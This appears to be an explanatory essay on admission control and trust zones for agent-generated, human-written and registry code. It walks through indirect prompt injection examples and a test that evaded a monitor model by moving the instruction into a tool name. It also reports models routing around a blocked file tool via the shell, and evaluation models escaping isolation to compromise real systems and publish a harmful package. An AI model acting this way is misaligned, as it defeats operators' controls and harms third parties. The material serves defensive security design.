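# Uniform admission control for human-written, agent-generated and external code in systems run by AI agents

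## What is being admitted, and what admission means

Admission control is the step at which a computer system decides, before a component runs, whether to allow it and with which privileges. This step matters more now that AI agents install, write and configure parts of the systems they work in. A component of such a system may come from an engineer, an agent on the same machine, or a public registry of shared software. Uniform admission is a proposed rule that the same component, with the same evidence about it and the same requested privileges, gets the same decision whatever its origin. The contrasting approach relies on trust zones, parts of a system whose contents all receive the same privileges because of where they are or who put them there.

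### An agent-operated system

An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only take in text and produce text. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the agent as a program that runs in a loop. In each pass, the model chooses the next steps, ordinary code carries them out, and the results go back to the model for the next pass. The loop runs until the task is complete, the agent reaches a resource limit or the platform intervenes, and nobody can tell beforehand how many passes that will take. Engineers call the ordinary code around the model a harness. It gives the model a set of tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a name and arguments, for example to read a file, query a database or send a message.

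A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it. Sharma and Shah (2026) base their whole design in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* on this distinction. They treat all model output as a proposal that deterministic code must approve before any file, process or network connection changes. Steinder and Franke also make the platform responsible for safety, arguing that it can enforce what can only be requested in a prompt. Both works are position papers, so they argue for an architecture more than they test one.

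The agent can also add components to the system around it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) is a design proposal and claims no completed experiments. It uses OpenClaw, an assistant that works on its user's files, browser and connected services, as the example of a wider class of agents. These agents install skills, plugins and tool wrappers, which run with the agent's privileges. Agents write components too. The AgenticOS workshop, held in Pittsburgh in March 2026, listed among its topics the safe execution of agent-generated code, and agents that tune operating-system kernels and update policies (*Agentic OS*, 2026). One talk presented an exploratory study of language models that write security controls, in this case rules for a web application firewall, which blocks hostile traffic to a website.

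### Artifacts and their origins

An artifact is anything a system can load that changes what it does. A program is the obvious example. A policy is another: a set of machine-readable rules that determine what is permitted or how resources are shared, such as the firewall rules just mentioned.

An adapter is code that translates between the system and a service, device or tool, and it usually holds the credentials for whatever it connects to. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture separate from Sharma and Shah's despite the name, gives several examples. An adapter for MCP, a common protocol between models and tools, turns an instruction into a tool call and attaches the authorization for it. An adapter for a web service adds the access credentials and a key that keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice. In that architecture, the adapter only passes on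 the operation, and other code determines whether it is allowed.

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to gain an ability. The instructions matter as much as the scripts because the model acts on both. Among the failures of such systems, Li and colleagues list an imported workflow whose hidden instructions subvert the user's task. This attack can work without any malicious code.

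Any of these artifacts can come with a manifest, a file that states its identity, its contents and the privileges it requests.

Suppose a company's accounting agent needs an adapter that reads supplier invoices from one folder and writes entries to the company's ledger. The adapter's manifest requests two privileges, to read that folder and to append entries to that ledger. The adapter does not need to delete entries, make payments or open the payroll files. An engineer at the company writes one copy. The agent writes another because it found nothing suitable on the machine. A third copy comes from a public registry. The three copies cover the possible origins of an artifact, which are a person, a local tool or agent, and an outside source. The agent is the generator of the second copy, the usual term for a model or tool that produces an artifact automatically.

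Origins are usually more mixed than this. A coding assistant may have written half of the engineer's lines, and the engineer may have taken the PDF-parsing code from the same public registry. The agent may have started from an example in the registry package's documentation, and the maintainers of that package may have used a model too. A label such as "human-written" records one fact about such an artifact, perhaps only the name on the last edit. A fuller account requires provenance, a verifiable record of who made the artifact, how, and from what.

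### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

The system makes four different decisions between someone submitting the invoice adapter and a number appearing in the ledger.

| Decision | Question | When | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Who is this? | When a request arrives | The system confirms that the request to install the adapter comes from the accounting agent's account |
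| Admission | May this artifact run, and with which privileges? | Before the artifact runs | The adapter may run, with read access to the invoice folder and append access to the ledger |
| Authorization | May this operation happen? | When the artifact attempts an operation | The adapter tries to delete a ledger entry; it holds no permission to delete, and the attempt fails |
| Runtime mediation | Is this effect allowed now? | Just before the effect | The adapter proposes an entry for an invoice that the company booked yesterday, and the system refuses it |

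The gate is the component that makes and enforces the admission decision. Runtime mediation is the job of a mediator, which is trusted code that checks each effect an artifact proposes and is the only code that can carry it out.

Some of these terms have changed meaning over time. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person or other outside party that makes a request. Its glossary defines "authorize" as granting access to a principal, the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. Later engineers mostly use "authorization" for checking a request against existing permissions, as the table does. In that usage, admission grants the permissions that requests are later checked against.

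Authorization and runtime mediation need different inputs. Authorization compares an operation with a permission, and the answer stays the same unless someone changes the permissions. Mediation also needs the content of the proposed effect, such as the amount of an invoice, and the current state of the system, such as whether the ledger already contains that invoice and whether the month is still open. One piece of software can do both. Sharma and Shah send every tool call through a single pipeline that checks its format, applies policy, looks for risks such as sensitive data leaving the system, and checks the budget. The tool runs only after these checks, in a restricted environment, and the pipeline then checks the output and writes a log entry.

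"Admission" has more than one meaning in this literature. In *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), it is a decision about a single action. The controller takes a proposed action, a snapshot of the system and evidence. It aborts if it cannot finish verifying within its budget, denies the action if authorization fails, and then tests the evidence against each obligation that policy attaches to the action. This is runtime mediation in the table above. Sharma and Shah's proposal is much closer to the admission of artifacts. They call for a privileged step that binds each newly discovered tool to a scope of permissions, mediation requirements and an audit policy before any agent uses it.

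Admission also combines two defenses that the computer scientist Butler Lampson lists separately in his slides on security. One is to exclude bad code, for instance by code signing. The other is to let it in but restrict what it can do, by sandboxing and access control, which he marks as the hardest to implement. An admission gate uses the first defense when it rejects code, and adds the second if it also sets privileges for the code it accepts.

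### The Kubernetes sequence

The term has its most concrete meaning in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that runs software across a cluster of machines. The software comes as container images, each of which packages a program with the files it needs. Kubernetes runs one or more containers as a unit called a pod. To start a pod, a person or program sends a description of it to the cluster's API server. The Kubernetes 1.36 documentation describes what happens next.

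The server first authenticates the request by trying its authentication modules in turn until one succeeds. If none does, it rejects the request with error code 401. It then checks authorization by comparing the user name, the requested action and the affected object with the policies in force. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob is allowed only to read pods in one project, so the server denies his requests to create a pod there or read pods in another project. If every authorization module denies a request, the server returns error code 403.

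The request then reaches the admission controllers, which, unlike the authorization modules, can examine the contents of the object that the user is trying to create or change. They run in two phases. Mutating controllers may alter the object, for example by filling in a default limit on processor use, and validating controllers may then accept or reject the result. A single rejection in either phase ends the request. If the object passes, the server checks its format and writes it to the cluster's store. Requests that only read objects skip admission.

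Most of the tests at this stage concern structure. *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, a guide from the policy software maker Kyverno, gives the example of a built-in controller that compares the resources a new deployment requests with the limit for its part of the cluster. Other common rules require certain labels or reject containers that request elevated privileges. A controller can also query an outside service about the images in a pod. The server sends a list of the images, and the service returns true or false with an optional reason, such as "image currently blacklisted" in the documentation's sample refusal.

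Kubernetes puts authorization before admission, while the table above puts it after, because the authorization applies to different operations. Kubernetes authorizes the request to create the pod, which a person or program makes before the pod exists. The table's authorization covers what the invoice adapter attempts once it is running. A user who is allowed to create pods can still submit one that the gate should refuse, so permission to install an artifact cannot replace a decision about the artifact itself.

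The same documentation shows how much depends on configuration. An administrator who copied its sample settings for the image check would have a server that keeps an approval for 50 seconds and lets pods through when the outside service fails. Users can also attach a note to a pod asking for an emergency override, and Kubernetes does not validate what they write. Letting pods through on failure contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system should refuse unless it has a reason to permit. They argued that a faulty mechanism that refuses by default tends to refuse legitimate requests, so somebody soon complains, whereas a fault in one that permits by default may go unnoticed.

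Even a well-configured gate has little information to use when safety depends on circumstances. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes adding a further layer of judgment on top of a gate's rules, gives the example of a command that prunes a directory. Whether the command is safe may depend on whether other restorable backups exist, and a rule about the structure of the request cannot determine that. The invoice adapter has the same problem, because no inspection before it runs can establish whether next week's invoice is genuine.

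### Four ideas from older security work

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for it because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. For the invoice adapter, the smallest set is the two privileges in its manifest, and any privilege it holds beyond those is over-grant.

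A capability is an unforgeable permission to perform named operations on a named resource. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket that proves its holder's right of access to the object it names. Sharma and Shah's version can also limit the range of parameters and the hours of validity, and it can require a person's approval. The adapter would hold one capability for the folder and another for the ledger, but none for payroll, so it could not open the payroll files.

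The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system whose failure breaks its security guarantees. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Lampson adds configuration and advises keeping the base small and simple. With configuration included, an agent that rewrites a policy file can change the trusted computing base without changing any code. Sharma and Shah include the policy engine, the mediation layer, the sandbox controls and the audit log in the base, but exclude the language model.

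When a program tries to reach another program, data or a device, a reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking: nobody can tamper with it, it always runs, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. He added that any programs for which a system suspends the checks become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed to do so because most of it ran with the memory checks off, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify. The same reasoning applies to any artifact that a modern system exempts from checking because it came from a favored source.

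Anderson's second requirement also shows why admission alone is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder, who called the corresponding principle complete mediation, distrusted any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. An admission decision is a remembered result, since the gate checks the adapter once and the system relies on that check for as long as the adapter runs.

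### When the copies are identical

In the hardest variant of the invoice example, the adapters from the engineer, the agent and the registry are byte-identical, whether written independently or copied, and have the same manifest. Given the same inputs, privileges and environment, they will behave alike. A system with trust zones may still give the engineer's copy broad access to the accounting service, let the agent's copy inherit all the agent's privileges, and confine the registry's copy to a sandbox.

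Uniform admission requires the gate to make the same decision when the artifact, the evidence and the requested privileges are the same and only the author differs. The gate can still decide differently about two adapters if their files differ, if one manifest also requests the right to delete entries, or if one adapter has different evidence, such as a colleague's review, a test log or a proof about the code. When the files are identical, a review of the engineer's copy also applies to the other two, as long as the gate can establish that the bytes match.

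## How trust zones give generated components too much privilege

In a system with trust zones, the agent's copy is the most worrying of the three identical invoice adapters. It inherits all of the agent's permissions but needs very few of them, and text from outside the company may have influenced what the agent wrote.

### Trust zones, sandboxes and capabilities

A trust zone has a boundary, a set of privileges and a membership rule. The boundary can be a folder, a user account, a machine or a network. Membership depends only on where an artifact is or who put it there, so nobody has to examine the artifact itself.

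Workspace Trust, a feature of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, assigns trust by folder. The editor can run code from the project folder a user opens, for example to build or test the project, so the user decides whether to trust that folder. An unfamiliar folder opens in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, automated tasks, debugging and extensions, according to the feature's documentation (*Workspace Trust*). Trust in a folder extends to all its subfolders. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent folder, so that a repository's location on disk determines whether it is trusted.

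Extensions form another zone. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, VS Code runs extensions in a process that has the same permissions as the editor. An extension that draws a virtual pet can therefore read and write the user's files, make network requests and start other programs.

A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and other resources a process can reach while it runs, whoever wrote the code. Engineers can sandbox a whole zone or a single program with its own limits. A sandbox's boundary often differs from a zone's. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, VS Code's sandbox for agents covers the shell commands an agent runs but not its built-in tools for editing files. An agent in a single trusted folder therefore acts partly inside the sandbox and partly outside it.

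Unlike a zone, a capability does not depend on a component's location. Moving the invoice adapter to another folder may change its zone, but not its capability to append to the ledger.

Rings are ordered trust zones, each with all the privileges of the rings outside it and some more. Processors use them to separate the core of the operating system, in ring 0, from ordinary programs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four rings for coding agents, with the language model's plans and code in the outer rings and deterministic enforcement code in ring 0. Rings alone still give components privileges they don't need. For example, if only an inner ring may append to the ledger, the invoice adapter has to run in that ring and receives all its other privileges too. The paper therefore adds tokens for individual permissions, which an agent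 can narrow but not widen when it passes them on.

### The size of an over-grant

Let A(z) be the set of permissions that belong to zone z. For a component c, let G(c) be the permissions the system grants it and N(c) the permissions its task needs. The zone rule is

G(c) = A(zone of the producer of c)

and the over-grant is the set difference

G(c) − N(c).

The first formula depends on the component only through its producer, so the component's code, its manifest and any evidence about it do not affect the result. A rule based on location usually produces the same result, because an agent usually writes into its own zone.

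In an example with invented numbers, the company's accounting zone carries 40 permissions, and the invoice adapter needs three of them: to list the invoice folder, to read a file in that folder and to append an entry to the ledger. (The adapter's manifest groups these three permissions into two privileges.) Under the zone rule, the agent's copy receives all 40, an over-grant of 37. The excess includes permission to delete ledger entries, make payments, open the payroll files and save new programs in the workspace.

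Some suppliers send scanned invoices, so the adapter writes a helper that extracts text from images. The helper needs only one permission, to read a file in the invoice folder. Because it runs in the adapter's zone, it receives 40 permissions, an over-grant of 39. With ten such helpers, the zone still has 40 permissions, but eleven programs can now open the payroll files without needing to. An attacker could reach those files through a flaw in any one of these programs.

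Restricting the adapter by hand would not solve this. Suppose an engineer limits it to its three permissions plus a fourth that lets it save the helpers it writes to the workspace. Each helper would still run with 40 permissions. As long as something in the zone will run a saved program, permission to save programs there effectively grants all the zone's permissions.

These counts are only a rough measure. They give listing a folder the same weight as making a payment, and they assume that somebody knows N(c). A manifest lists what the producer asked for, which may be more than the component needs. Records of past use can leave out permissions it does need. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, points out that a permission no run has used may still be needed for a rare recovery procedure.

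### How outside text gains the zone's authority

An over-grant is most dangerous when an outsider can influence what the component does. With an agent, this can happen in four ordinary steps.

While writing the invoice adapter, the agent looks up a supplier's documentation, and one page includes an instruction to add a "diagnostic" program to the project. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads for its task. The model receives the page and the user's request in the same input and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from the page's. GitHub warns in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that such an attack can expose access tokens and confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent.

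The agent then writes a file into the workspace, which may be a program, a configuration file or a note for later sessions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested what happens to such files in three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent had written to its memory file appeared in the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. In the least restrictive permission mode, each agent could also rewrite its own settings file, though the experiment did not show that the products adopt such changes.

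Next, a loader picks up the file and trusts it because of its location. A VS Code project can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to the agent. Microsoft's guide to secure development with AI in VS Code warns that these servers can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project. The user may have trusted the project weeks before the file existed. Snowflake's desktop agent also relies on a decision about the whole workspace. According to Snowflake's *Security*, its automatic commands, MCP servers, sub-agents, project skills and file access stay disabled until the user trusts the folder, although other approval steps can follow.

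Finally, the file runs with the authority of the zone, which can be very broad on a developer's own machine. GitLab tells users in *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that agents on their machines run without container isolation and have direct access to system resources. Agents also pass this authority on to other agents. In all 45 relevant runs by Li, Huang and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

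A web page with no permissions has now determined what a program with 40 permissions does. Security researchers call the agent between them a confused deputy. In 1988, Hardy described a confused deputy as a privileged program that serves two masters and cannot separate the authority it gets from each. Hegelich and colleagues apply this description to coding agents. In the invoice example, the web page determines how the agent uses the company's authority.

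The underlying weakness is ambient authority, where naming a resource is enough to act on it. Hardy's remedy was to combine the name and the permission in a capability that the caller has to provide. The web page could still name the payroll files, but it would have no permission to send with the name.

### What current coding agents lack

*Ring-0 by Default*, named after the most privileged processor ring, argues that a coding agent already does the work of an operating system by managing files, processes, network connections and extensions, but runs everything the model outputs with the user's full authority.

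Li, Huang and colleagues looked in coding agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found a close match for 11 and no counterpart for 65, including privilege levels, resource quotas and signed packages. Another 26 exist in a weakened form, where protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that can be bypassed. The other 14 work differently from the originals. An audit log, for example, loses its purpose if the agent can rewrite it. Only four of the 11 close matches are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the machine it runs on, so the space inside that boundary is in effect one trust zone.

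The team reached most of these verdicts (84) by analyzing product documentation and design. It also tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments, which matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to weakened for two. The 25 are not a random sample, because the researchers chose mechanisms that they could test safely in a container and gave priority to those whose verdict the documentation could not settle. All the experiments used particular versions of the three products, with one model and no person at the keyboard. Most conditions with a live model had only five runs, and a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. The study identifies missing boundaries but does not estimate how often attacks would succeed.

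In one experiment, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, but a shell command could write to the same path. In all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. In another experiment, a process under any of the three products could read the environment variables of any other process belonging to the same user. Programs often keep secrets such as access keys in these variables, so a generated script that needs no secrets can read those of the user's other processes.

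### Lowering the trust of everything an agent makes

One way to repair the zone rule is to make a component's trust level depend on what went into it. The low-water-mark rule, which comes from research in the 1970s on protecting data from improper changes, does this. Every program and file has an integrity level. A program that reads a file at a lower level drops to that level, and nothing it writes afterwards can rank higher. For an output o that agent a produces from inputs i₁ to iₙ, this means

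level(o) = min(level(a), level(i₁), …, level(iₙ)).

The FreeBSD operating system has a module called LOMAC that enforces such a rule. According to its manual page, Debian's *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, if a program's grade is higher than the object's, the module lowers the program to the object's grade. It can also revoke shared memory that the program has already opened.

The rule would stop the attack through the supplier's documentation. The agent would drop to the level of outside text when it read the page, and the diagnostic program would have that same low level no matter which folder the agent saved it in.

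The rule would demote almost everything else as well. Suppose each item an agent reads has an independent 5 percent chance of coming from outside. The chance that 50 items include none from outside is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The invoice adapter's invoices all come from outside the company, so it would be demoted at the first one and lose the right to append to the ledger, which is its purpose. If the model's training data counted as an input, nothing the model generated could start above the level of the open web.

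Operating-system researchers met this problem long before coding agents existed. A Stony Brook University project page uses the term self-revocation for when a program loses privileges through demotion and then fails in ways its programmers did not prepare for. A stricter rule that never demotes programs avoids these failures, but it also forbids some safe operations. Programs cannot easily avoid demotion either. In LOMAC, reading low-integrity data demotes a program even if the data arrives through a pipe, the usual Unix channel between programs, as LOMAC's developer Tim explained in the mailing-list thread *LWM*. Coding agents routinely use pipes to connect shell commands.

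Hegelich and colleagues tested a related rule, a lock that recognizes only two states, tainted and untainted. It rejected 10 of the 12 harmless software tasks in their test. Their own system, which has four levels, including intermediate ones for sanitized and derived material, rejected none of those tasks and blocked all 12 multi-step attacks. Because they wrote both the system and this small set of tests, the result is better evidence that the two-state lock rejects harmless tasks than that their own system is reliable.

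Under the low-water-mark rule, a component's level still depends on its producer's history. Two byte-identical adapters would have different levels if only one producer had read a web page. To make the rule usable, a system needs a way to raise a component's level again after a check. That check would be an admission decision about the artifact itself.

### The zone as a ceiling

Another repair keeps the zone but uses it only as an upper limit. Each component also needs an individual grant, I(c), and receives the permissions that appear in both:

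G(c) = A(zone) ∩ I(c).

If the adapter's individual grant lists exactly the three permissions it needs, the over-grant is zero. Suppose instead that somebody approves a manifest with two more, to delete ledger entries and to change the company's bank details. The accounting zone's 40 permissions are the ceiling, and they include deleting entries but not changing bank details. The adapter therefore receives four permissions, one more than it needs. When the adapter writes its helper, the adapter's own grant becomes the helper's ceiling, so the helper cannot receive access to the payroll files because the adapter has none.

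Silverlock calculates the ceiling when a task begins. It starts with a template that an operator has written for that type of task, such as a nightly reconciliation that may read three database tables and post to one channel. It intersects this template with the authority of the person who started the task and of the agent service, then applies the rules of the resource's owner and the organization. The agent can request less than the ceiling but never more.

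Permissions can also shrink during the task. For example, an agent that reads protected data may lose the ability to contact outside destinations. This resembles the low-water-mark rule, but the operator specifies in advance which events remove which permissions. Silverlock states that a broad policy of this kind will block harmless activity along with attacks, but gives no measurements of how often harmless activity is blocked.

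In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built and tested CapScope, which uses both a permission ceiling and individual grants to control a coding agent that delegates work to sub-agents. Before the agent opens any file, a language model predicts which permissions the task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code validates the prediction and makes it the fixed ceiling. When the agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and CapScope drops any that the ceiling does not cover. CapScope then checks every tool call against the calling sub-agent's permissions.

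In the main example, one sub-agent runs tests and another edits source code. A planted test prints an official-looking request to replace a signing key with one the attacker controls. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a policy for the whole task has to allow edits to that file. The sub-agent that reads the request, however, can run tests but cannot edit source code.

The experiment combined five Python repair tasks, five places to hide an injection, four permission systems and three trials, which makes 300 runs, or 75 for each system. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three other systems, which used ambient authority or a single policy for the whole task. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others, so the extra security meant at most four fewer repairs in this test. A single policy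 for the whole task limits permissions but doesn't grant them individually, and in these results it was much weaker than a limit combined with individual grants.

CapScope does not help when the sub-agent that reads an injection already has the permission the attacker wants. It also checks commands but not what happens when they run. A permitted test command runs code from the repository, and that code can do whatever the process can do, so Bouras and colleagues also recommend a sandbox. Someone or something still has to decide how large each grant should be and what evidence it requires. For that decision, *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes stronger controls for artifacts with more authority.

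### When every member receives a capability

Individual grants achieve little if the system gives one to every component that requests one. Browsers, for example, separate websites by web origin, which is roughly the site's address, regardless of who wrote the code. A shop's own program, advertising scripts and analytics scripts all run under the shop's address, so they form one trust zone. Under WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to AI agents, any of them can remove or replace the others' tools.

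*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tries to divide this zone with capabilities. The browser gives each script that registers a tool an unforgeable capability, which a script must present to replace or remove that tool. Attacks that tried to replace or remove a tool succeeded in all 20 attempts without this defense and in none of 20 with it.

The capability also served as one sign that a tool was trustworthy, but this use of it failed. When a tool's description contained malicious instructions, the attack succeeded in 69 of 80 attempts without any defense and in 71 of 80 with trust labels alone. The attacker in these tests is a script under the same web origin, such as a compromised advertising script. It registers its tool in the normal way and receives a valid capability, so the label marks the tool as legitimate. A site may load a script without trusting it, and the browser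 cannot tell which scripts the site trusts. In the notation above, I(c) is the same for every member, so the intersection gives the same result as the zone rule.

Attacks became rare only when a second model, with no permission to use tools, read the content itself. Attacks through tool descriptions then succeeded in none of 80 attempts, and those through tool results in two of 80. However, an attacker who knew the second model's prompt got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past it by moving the instruction into the tool's name. The prototype also uses JavaScript to imitate some protections that would have to be built into a browser. Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers record which script registered each tool, and that sites declare which scripts they trust.

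### The case for keeping zones

Zones are popular because they require little of people. VS Code once had a separate warning for each feature that could run a project's code. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, called this a losing battle, because users kept meeting slightly different prompts and each new vulnerability required another one. The VS Code team tried a discreet notification that appeared as late as possible, but people ignored it. In user studies, some thought they had broken the editor and started troubleshooting. The team settled on asking one question when a folder opens, with an option to trust the parent folder and everything in it.

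Granting privileges to each component individually could easily lead to too much privilege again. An agent that writes 50 components in a day would create 50 decisions, and a person who has to make them all will soon approve them without reading them. Silverlock's templates and CapScope's automatic predictions avoid this, but a mistake in a template or prediction then affects every component it covers.

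Zones also limit how far a compromise spreads, without requiring anyone to know what a component needs. An attacker who takes over the invoice adapter gains 40 permissions, but none for the engineering or personnel systems, even if the adapter's manifest is false. A simple boundary is also easier to check. Li, Huang and colleagues used Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to assess common defenses. They judged that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three, but that systems that control tools through capabilities only partly meet the requirement to be verifiable.

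The claim that zones are easy to understand is more doubtful. In January 2026, the security company Jamf described attackers who publish malicious repositories, often as part of a fake recruitment process. When a victim opens one and agrees to trust its author, VS Code processes the project's task file, which can run the attacker's commands. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust is the protection against this attack, and that these users had said they trusted code they did not trust. One critic said that after years of using the editor he still did not know exactly what Restricted Mode was. Imms acknowledged that the core editor cannot determine everything that trust enables, because extensions also depend on the setting. So although the trust question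 is simple, nobody can give users a full list of the permissions they grant by answering yes.

Microsoft acknowledges that Workspace Trust cannot stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode, and that a decision to trust something does not certify that its actions are safe. Imms doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, but new folders now open in it by default, according to the current documentation.

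A cautious default does little to restrict components an agent generates. VS Code disables agents in Restricted Mode, so an agent can work only in a folder the user has already trusted, and every file it writes there starts in the trusted zone.

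## The case for one admission rule, and the objections to it

A system that trusts a folder in effect admits whatever an agent saves there. The case for replacing trusted folders with a uniform admission rule depends on how well an artifact's origin predicts the harm it could do.

### What uniformity requires

A gate's decision D is either a refusal or a set of granted privileges. It depends on the artifact a, the evidence e about it and the privileges p it requests, and it may also depend on the origin o. The gate is uniform if

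D(a, e, p, o₁) = D(a, e, p, o₂)

for every artifact, body of evidence, request and pair of origins, as long as the company's policy and the target machine stay the same. This is an invariance: changing one input leaves the result as it was. An operator can test for it by editing the origin field of a submission and running the gate again. The test has a blind spot if the gate uses a language model, because the model may guess the origin from the style of the code and penalize it even without a label.

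Evidence here means information about the artifact that would be equally valid for any identical copy, such as a test log, a proof, or a record that a reviewer read those exact bytes. A statement of origin alone does not count. If it did, the engineer's and the agent's copies of the invoice adapter would never have equal evidence, and the definition would be empty because even a trust zone would count as uniform. A signature is evidence if it confirms that a reviewer approved the file, but it is only a record of origin if it confirms nothing more than the author's name.

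A uniform gate can still use different procedures for different artifacts, depending on what the artifact is and which privileges it requests. It may require a proof for an adapter that writes to the ledger but only a quick scan for a script that formats dates. It may send programs to an automatic analyzer and a skill's written instructions to a person.

The company can also keep its records of origin. If a model version is found to mishandle credit notes, engineers can use the records to find and retest every adapter it wrote. The company can even set audit rates by origin after admission, for example auditing 10 percent of registry adapters and 2 percent of those from engineers. Holding registry adapters back until the audit was finished would break uniformity, because the company would then admit an engineer's adapter but not an identical registry copy with the same evidence.

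*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate work to one another, applies one rule to local and outside sources when authorizing operations, a decision related to admitting code. Neither agent-generated content nor outside input can authorize an operation. The design does trust some components, including the policy, the delegation records, and the code that makes and enforces decisions. A uniform gate also has to start from some trusted code, since the gate cannot admit itself.

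### The argument and its premises

The case for a uniform rule rests on three premises. The harm an artifact can do depends on what it does and what it is allowed to access, its origin is a weak and often mixed sign of these, and being produced locally does not make it safe. If they hold, a favorable origin should not lower the requirements for admission.

The claim about harm is hard to dispute for identical files. Brandes accounts for access by scoring an artifact together with its use. The same container image gets a low authority score in a disposable sandbox and the highest score as the base of a production system. Brandes also observes that a company may permit thousands of packages from npm, the public JavaScript registry, yet deny a third-party build step access to its secrets. Both come from outside, but the build step could do more damage. Brandes describes this as common practice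 but does not measure how common it is.

Origin does affect what happens after admission, because the author or maintainer decides what the next version contains and whether anyone repairs a flaw. A gate can check each new version as a new artifact, but it cannot supply a repair if nobody writes one.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence available at the gate doesn't cover everything an artifact does. Two adapters with equally good test results may differ in a line that no test reached. Origin could help predict what the tests missed, so the argument also depends on the claim that origin is a poor predictor of this.

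One reason to accept that claim is that people often cannot tell where code came from. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers rarely see which lines a model wrote, and infer authorship from descriptions, tests and the contributor's behavior. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that developers often failed to recognize generated code when nobody told them its origin.

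Technical detection of a program's origin gives only a statistical answer. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) instructs a model to favor certain initial letters in the names and comments it writes. Someone with the secret key can then test whether those letters appear more often than expected by chance. In most configurations, the test recognized over 90 percent of marked programs and wrongly flagged 1 to 5 percent of unmarked ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs carry the mark, and the test finds 90 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it also flags 45 of the other 900, so a third of the flagged programs are unmarked. The method works only on code from a model that received the instruction, and renaming the variables could weaken the mark. Even a correct detection does not show whether the program is safe.

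The origin of code can still be informative. The position paper *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents routinely call on software packages that do not exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. Agents also often lack the organizational knowledge that experienced developers use to fill in incomplete instructions. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the invoice adapter can therefore look for these specific faults.

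Two AI companies' reports about their own models support the claim that local production does not make an artifact safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods without supervision. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

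OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a separate incident in which models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and that would have counted as local under a rule that trusts local products.

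Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training of models to act as people intend. That explanation still supports the premise, because a false belief about the environment can make a model's work dangerous. An agent that mistakes the company's ledger for a test copy could write a harmful adapter while trying to do its task well.

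One of Anthropic's incidents also involved misplaced trust in a source. A model published a harmful package on the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which Anthropic believes treated packages from that registry as safe to install. The package was unsafe to run even though it came from a familiar registry and an AI developer's own model.

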